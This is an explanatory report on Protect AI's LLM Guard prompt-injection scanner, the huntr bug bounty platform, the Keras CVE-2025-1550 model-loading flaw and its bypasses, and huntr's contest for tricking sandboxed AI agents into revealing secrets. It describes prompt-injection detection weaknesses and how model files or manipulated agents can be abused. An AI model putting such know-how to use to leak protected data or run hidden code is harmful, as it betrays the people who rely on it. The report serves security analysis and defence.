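Adjusting the threshold doesn't solve this. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) found that Protect AI's detector best balanced precision and recall at a threshold of 0.002. At that setting, the scanner would reject a prompt that it scored as 99% likely to be harmless. The paper presents this as a sign that the detector's scores don't suit the test, not as a recommended setting.

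All these tests use fixed attacks, and an attacker who adapts to a particular detector would get past it more often.

### The last release and the closed repository

LLM Guard's developers released nothing for nine months after August 2024. The last release, version 0.3.16, came out on 19 May 2025, three weeks after Palo Alto Networks agreed to buy Protect AI. This version fixed a serious bug in the Regex and BanSubstrings scanners, which had removed only the first match in a text. If a prompt contained two customer numbers, for example, the second could still reach the language model.

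LLM Guard was still popular when its owners gave it up. By June 2026, the download counter Pepy showed about 270,000 downloads in 30 days, compared with 13,000 reported by Protect AI in January 2024. Both figures include automated downloads. Versions older than 0.3.16 still have the bug, and they made up about 39% of downloads in the latest quarter.

The owners archived the repository that July. Cankurt reports that Protect AI said it no longer maintains the project or its models on Hugging Face. The models matter as much as the code because the injection detector can't learn to detect new attacks without retraining.

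Existing installations keep working, and the MIT licence still lets anyone use and change the code. But users now have to deal with new flaws themselves, including those in the many packages that LLM Guard depends on. The Secrets scanner won't get updates for new access key formats. The last release doesn't support Python 3.13 or later, so users will eventually have to choose between keeping an old version of Python and changing the library.

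### Forks and replacements

LLM Guard Rails, a fork of the archived LLM Guard project, has reached version 0.3.18 and supports Python 3.13 and 3.14. Its developers list fixes for two known vulnerabilities in packages that LLM Guard uses, and for a bug that made Anonymize ignore the user's choice of language. Switching to the fork is the easiest option for existing users, but the listed changes don't include a retrained injection detector, so the detector's weaknesses probably remain.

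For new applications, Cankurt recommends NeMo Guardrails or Guardrails AI, two maintained toolkits that developers can run on their own machines. NeMo Guardrails also lets developers write rules for how a conversation may proceed, which takes more work to set up. Guardrails AI is closer to LLM Guard in some respects. For example, its toxicity check, described in Guardrails AI's *Check whether an LLM-generated response contains toxic language*, uses the same model as LLM Guard's.

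Ben suggests replacing only the scanners a team uses, which is sensible whatever product it chooses. Microsoft's Presidio, which Anonymize already relies on, can find personal data, but a developer would need to add a way to restore it. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 covers both prompt injections and jailbreaks. It comes in two sizes, and the larger was trained on several languages. Its results in Liu's agent tests were far better than Protect AI's, but the larger size caught only 10.4% of attacks on a third test set, made up of emails, tables and code. A team should therefore test any replacement on its own application's text before relying on it.

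## huntr: from paid bug reports to hacking contests, 2020 to 2026

Huntr paid people to find flaws in the software that AI developers build on, which neither ModelScan nor LLM Guard examines. From 2020, Adam Nygate ran the original site, huntr.dev, through a small company called 418sec. The company's three founders, Nygate, Mimoni and Slome, promoted the site on Amazon's open-source blog as a way to get paid for securing open-source code.

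### The move to AI software

After buying the site in August 2023, Protect AI moved it to huntr.com and listed only AI and machine-learning projects. Maintainers of other projects had to find another way to receive private reports. Huntr (2023) promised to keep their old data accessible until at least 30 November and to pay for existing reports confirmed by that date.

An ordinary software flaw still qualified if it affected an AI system. Huntr paid up to ten times the usual bounty for flaws that let an attacker read or change a model or its training data. Protect AI also planned monthly contests, starting with a $50,000 contest for flaws in Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running language models and similar systems. That contest covered software that people use, unlike the ones huntr runs today.

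The programme soon led to fixes. CyberMaterial's *AI bounty hunters uncover ML threats* describes four flaws in the model management system MLflow, one of which could have let attackers read sensitive files. MLflow 2.9.2 fixed all four. Transformers 4.36 fixed a critical flaw in a function that loaded pickle files from a remote repository without restrictions.

### One report, from submission to publication

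Under huntr's *Participation Guidelines* as of September 2025, a researcher who found, for example, that a program for running AI models let strangers read private files on its host computer had to demonstrate the attack on their own copy of the program, because huntr rejected attacks on live services. They then filled in a form with the demonstration and the exact set-up. Only the researcher, the maintainers whom huntr contacted and huntr's staff could see the report.

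Huntr invited the maintainer to confirm or reject the flaw. If the maintainer didn't answer, huntr's team ruled on the report within 45 days. It generally marked these reports as merely informative unless the flaw had a clear real-world effect.

Once the maintainer or huntr confirmed the flaw, the researcher earned a bounty and huntr assigned a CVE number if one was appropriate. Huntr usually agreed if a maintainer didn't want a CVE, but it could overrule them if the flaw put many users at serious risk. Huntr paid bounties monthly, typically on the 25th.

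Huntr also paid whoever fixed the flaw, normally the maintainer. The researcher's bounty didn't depend on a fix. Huntr scheduled the report for publication 90 days after submission, though maintainers could ask for more time. Such a deadline pressures maintainers, but if they do nothing, the details become public before there is a fix.

The rules excluded Protect AI's own software, so nobody could earn a bounty for a flaw in ModelScan or LLM Guard. Huntr also marked as informative most reports that a library would load a pickle file from the user's own computer, presumably because that danger was already well known.

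### Up to $3,000 for a flaw in a file format

In October 2024, huntr opened a separate programme for flaws in how model files store and load models. In *New top bounty*, huntr offered up to $1,500 for flaws involving pickle and up to $3,000 for those involving any other format. It asked mainly for files that ran an attacker's code when loaded and for backdoors hidden in the model itself. Huntr aimed to review these reports within 45 days too, but because the programme was new, it did not promise a CVE or a publication date.

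Researchers found CVE-2025-1550, a flaw in Keras, this way. A `.keras` file describes a model's layers in text, and Keras rebuilds the model from that description. Keras's safe mode, on by default, blocks the custom code in Lambda layers, but Keras barely checked what else the description named. An attacker could name an ordinary Python function in place of a layer, including one that runs system commands, and Keras would run it while loading the model.

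Two people seem to have found the flaw independently. Google issued the CVE in March 2025 and credited Gabriele Digregorio of the Politecnico di Milano, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-1550* (2025). Mevlüt Akçam, in *Inside CVE-2025-1550*, describes finding the flaw for huntr's file-format programme, and huntr writes in its introduction to the post that he did so before Google filed the CVE. Neither that post nor Protect AI's account of the flaw mentions telling Keras's developers. Huntr may have told them, but Digregorio's report led to the CVE.

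*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) reports that Keras 3.9 fixed the flaw with an allowlist that restricted imports mostly to Keras's own modules. The official record lists only versions before 3.8.0 as affected. If the paper is right, a user who relied on the record and upgraded only to 3.8 would still be exposed.

The fix was also incomplete, because attackers could misuse some functions inside Keras itself. Digregorio and a researcher at the security company JFrog separately found ways around the allowlist. JFrog's *Keras untrusted model arbitrary file write* (2025) lists every version from 3.0.0 up to but not including 3.11.0 as vulnerable to its attack. Google's security team told Digregorio and colleagues that loading an untrusted model is like running untrusted code, and that Python doesn't really allow a fully safe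 mode.

Huntr's reviewers may have missed a related problem. In February 2024, a researcher reported to huntr that Keras could load pickle data from a rarely used type of weights file. According to Digregorio and colleagues, huntr appears to have rejected the report, yet Keras's developers changed the code in January 2025 without issuing a CVE.

### From huntr to the paid scanner

Axios reported that Protect AI had planned since at least January 2024 to use huntr's findings to decide what Guardian should detect. The file-format programme gave the company a steady supply of findings. Some researchers used compression to hide dangerous code from scanners. Others combined several weaknesses that looked harmless separately.

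Protect AI reported that Guardian had warned Hugging Face users about models affected by the Keras flaw before the flaw became public. Several weeks after publication, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded a demonstration of the attack to Hugging Face. Guardian marked it as unsafe, while JFrog's scanner found no issue. The test came too late to confirm that Guardian had detected the flaw early. Guardian reported "No issue" for two attack files in skops, a format for scikit-learn models, because Protect AI had written no rules for it.

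Huntr suggested that researchers look at ModelScan for ideas, but Protect AI described the resulting improvements as additions to Guardian. Palo Alto Networks kept this arrangement when it became Protect AI's owner. Its *Reporting New Threats* presents huntr's community of more than 16,000 researchers as a source of threat data for the paid model scanning in Prisma AIRS. It adds that many of these threats won't appear in the US government's National Vulnerability Database. This gives customers a reason to buy the product but leaves everyone else less informed, although Hugging Face's users get some of the benefit through free warnings on model pages.

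### Half of the AI flaws stayed unfixed

The best figures on what became of huntr's reports come from *Towards Understanding Bug Bounties for AI/ML Open-Source Vulnerabilities in GitHub Repositories*, a poster by Ayala and Garcia (2025) at the 2025 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. They collected 6,427 reports from huntr's website and compared those on AI projects, published between September 2023 and February 2025, with older reports on other open-source software.

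Reports on AI projects took an average of 85.7 days to review. Among flaws with a severity rating, 49.5% of those in AI projects remained unfixed after publication, compared with 0.3% of those in other software.

Ayala and Garcia take this gap as a sign that AI flaws are harder to fix. The gap may also reflect a change in what huntr published. In 2023, one of huntr's first goals under Protect AI was to be able to publish reports even when a maintainer was uncooperative or silent. If the old site had mostly kept such reports private, nearly all its public reports would concern fixed flaws, regardless of the type of software. Maintainers had also had more time to fix the older flaws. The poster is therefore good evidence that many AI flaws stayed open, but weak evidence that AI projects are worse than others at fixing them.

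Most of the flaws were familiar kinds that security researchers have dealt with in ordinary web software for decades. The most common, at 11.3%, was path traversal, which lets an attacker reach files outside the folder the program should be using. The next most common were faulty access control, flaws that let attackers overload a program, and flaws that let them run system commands. The familiarity of these flaws somewhat weakens Protect AI's original argument that finding flaws in AI packages took rare skills, though it supports the argument that few people had been looking.

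About 72% of the rated AI flaws were high or critical in severity. That share is probably higher than in AI software as a whole, because huntr paid for serious flaws and marked many minor ones as informative.

Even a confirmed report might not reach the people at risk. Ayala and Garcia found that 44.4% of the AI flaws with CVE numbers were missing from the National Vulnerability Database, partly because the agency that runs it had fallen behind. Projects that relied on the database for alerts would not have received any about those flaws.

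### More reports than maintainers could check

In its guidelines, huntr recognised a duty not to overwhelm maintainers with poor reports. In 2023, it said it heavily penalised spammers and would soon let maintainers block reporters with a low reputation.

This wasn't enough for the Apache Software Foundation, which oversees many widely used open-source projects. Researchers who used huntr bypassed Apache's own reporting process, and Apache had checked their reports only as a courtesy. It stopped accepting them because "the volume exploded and the quality imploded", according to Apache's *huntr.com discontinued*. By then, most reports Apache received from any source involved a language model, but those from huntr seemed especially sloppy. Huntr also lacked a good way for Apache's own software to manage the reports. Apache told huntr of the decision and received no response.

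Apache gave no figures and wasn't sure of the cause. It suggested that AI tools had become more common, or that other bounty programmes had closed and their reporters had moved to huntr. Researchers could still send reports directly to Apache, but without a bounty.

Some maintainers started to limit the time they spent on reports. In *Addressing AI-slop in security*, ppkarwasz proposed that the maintainers of Log4j, Apache's logging library, quickly separate serious reports from questionable ones, which might wait weeks or months. ppkarwasz planned to spend no more than 20% of their Log4j time on AI-generated reports, regardless of how they were submitted.

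Bad reports that look convincing make the problem worse. ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped* explains that they take longer to investigate and reject, and a person has to look at every one. This also hurts honest researchers such as Shubham Shah, who complained in Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026) that organisations now took far longer to review genuine reports.

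Other programmes also cut back in 2026. Curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, ended its bounties early in the year after poor reports overwhelmed its small security team. The Internet Bug Bounty, the pooled fund behind Node.js's rewards, paused. In October, Google stopped taking reports on flaws in its open-source products because of a surge in automated submissions, most of them invalid, according to Arntz's *Google pauses open source bug bounty program after rise in AI submissions* (2026).

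Arntz argues that AI has made plausible reports easy to write, while checking them still takes human work. Bounties worsen this imbalance because someone who sends a hundred careless reports can profit if only one is right. But AI also finds real flaws, and Google and Microsoft use it on their own products, with checks to remove false and duplicate findings.

Before closing anything, GitHub tried stricter rules, and by May 2026 it required researchers to check any AI-assisted findings and supply a working demonstration. In July, it split its bounty programme into a public and a private scheme (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). Huntr already asked for a demonstration, so that rule alone probably wouldn't have solved its problem.

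### Huntr closes its open-source programme

Huntr chose to replace bug reports with contests. In *Stop Writing Reports, Start Breaking AI*, it complained of long reports, duplicate findings, arguments over severity and months of waiting for a decision. In a contest, software would check each attack immediately.

Huntr also cited the burden on maintainers as a major reason for the change. It didn't mention AI-written reports, but the burden it described matches Apache's complaint. The change also suited huntr's owner, as huntr said it would help strengthen the defences in Prisma AIRS.

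The change took place over one summer:

| Date in 2026 | What changed |
|---|---|
| 12 June | Huntr launched the contest site |
| 30 June | It stopped accepting reports on open-source software |
| 31 July | It froze the reports it already had |
| 30 August | Its promise of access to old reports ended |

Huntr said it would try to process as many waiting reports as possible before the freeze. Any it didn't finish would stay private and earn no bounty. Researchers could therefore go unpaid for a real flaw because huntr or a maintainer had been slow. Keeping the reports private makes it harder for attackers to exploit the flaws, but it also removes the pressure that a publication date puts on maintainers.

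Huntr advised maintainers to move to services such as GitHub Security Advisories, where researchers can report flaws privately. GitHub's service doesn't pay researchers for these reports.

The file-format programme stayed open. Huntr plans to turn it into a contest eventually, but has promised to give notice and process all pending reports first. This programme is more useful to Palo Alto Networks than the other older one because its reports directly improve the company's model scanning.

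### Three agents and $15,000

Huntr's *Inside Job* contest ended on 14 September 2026. Contestants won by getting one of three AI agents to reveal information it was supposed to keep secret. The agents ran in sandboxes, simulated environments sealed off from real companies' systems. One was a customer service assistant for a fashion retailer, and another helped a company's employees use their work apps. Both had to keep the names of their internal tools secret. The third answered questions about an engineering team's documents and had to protect a secret that someone had supposedly left in them by accident.

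Contestants had to type every attack by hand. Huntr banned anyone who used bots or scripts and deleted their scores. This kept out the kind of automation that had swamped bug bounties, but it made the contest less realistic because real attackers can automate their attempts.

Huntr ranked contestants for each agent and overall. For each agent, it ranked successful prompts from shortest to longest and paid the top five contestants between $100 and $600. In the overall ranking, contestants earned points for each agent they beat, and more points if few others had beaten it. The top 30 won between $70 and $1,600. Prizes totaled $10,200 for the overall ranking and $4,800 for the three agent rankings.

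The most anyone could win was $3,400, for coming first in everything. Someone who beat all three agents but finished outside the paid places would get nothing, whereas the old programme paid for each confirmed flaw. Prompt length is easy to measure, but a short attack isn't necessarily more dangerous than a long one. The overall ranking is more useful in this respect, because it rewards people for solving problems that most others can't.

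### Simulated agents in place of real software

Contests solve the problem Apache complained about, because no volunteer has to read a report. Software detects successful attacks, and huntr's staff handle disputes. Contests also test how well AI agents keep secrets, which matters more as companies give agents access to their data. Palo Alto Networks can use what it learns from the contests to improve Prisma AIRS.

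But the agents are simulations, so beating one doesn't fix anything people use. The old programme also supplied a commercial product, yet its reports led to free fixes for everyone who used MLflow or Transformers. Even when maintainers did nothing, users could learn of the flaw from the published report and protect themselves.

How much this loss matters depends on who looks for such flaws now. Large companies can search their own code with AI and pay staff to check the results. Many small open-source projects can't afford the staff. Outsiders can still report flaws to them directly, but without a bounty they have less reason to do the careful work that separates a useful report from the kind maintainers are trying to avoid.
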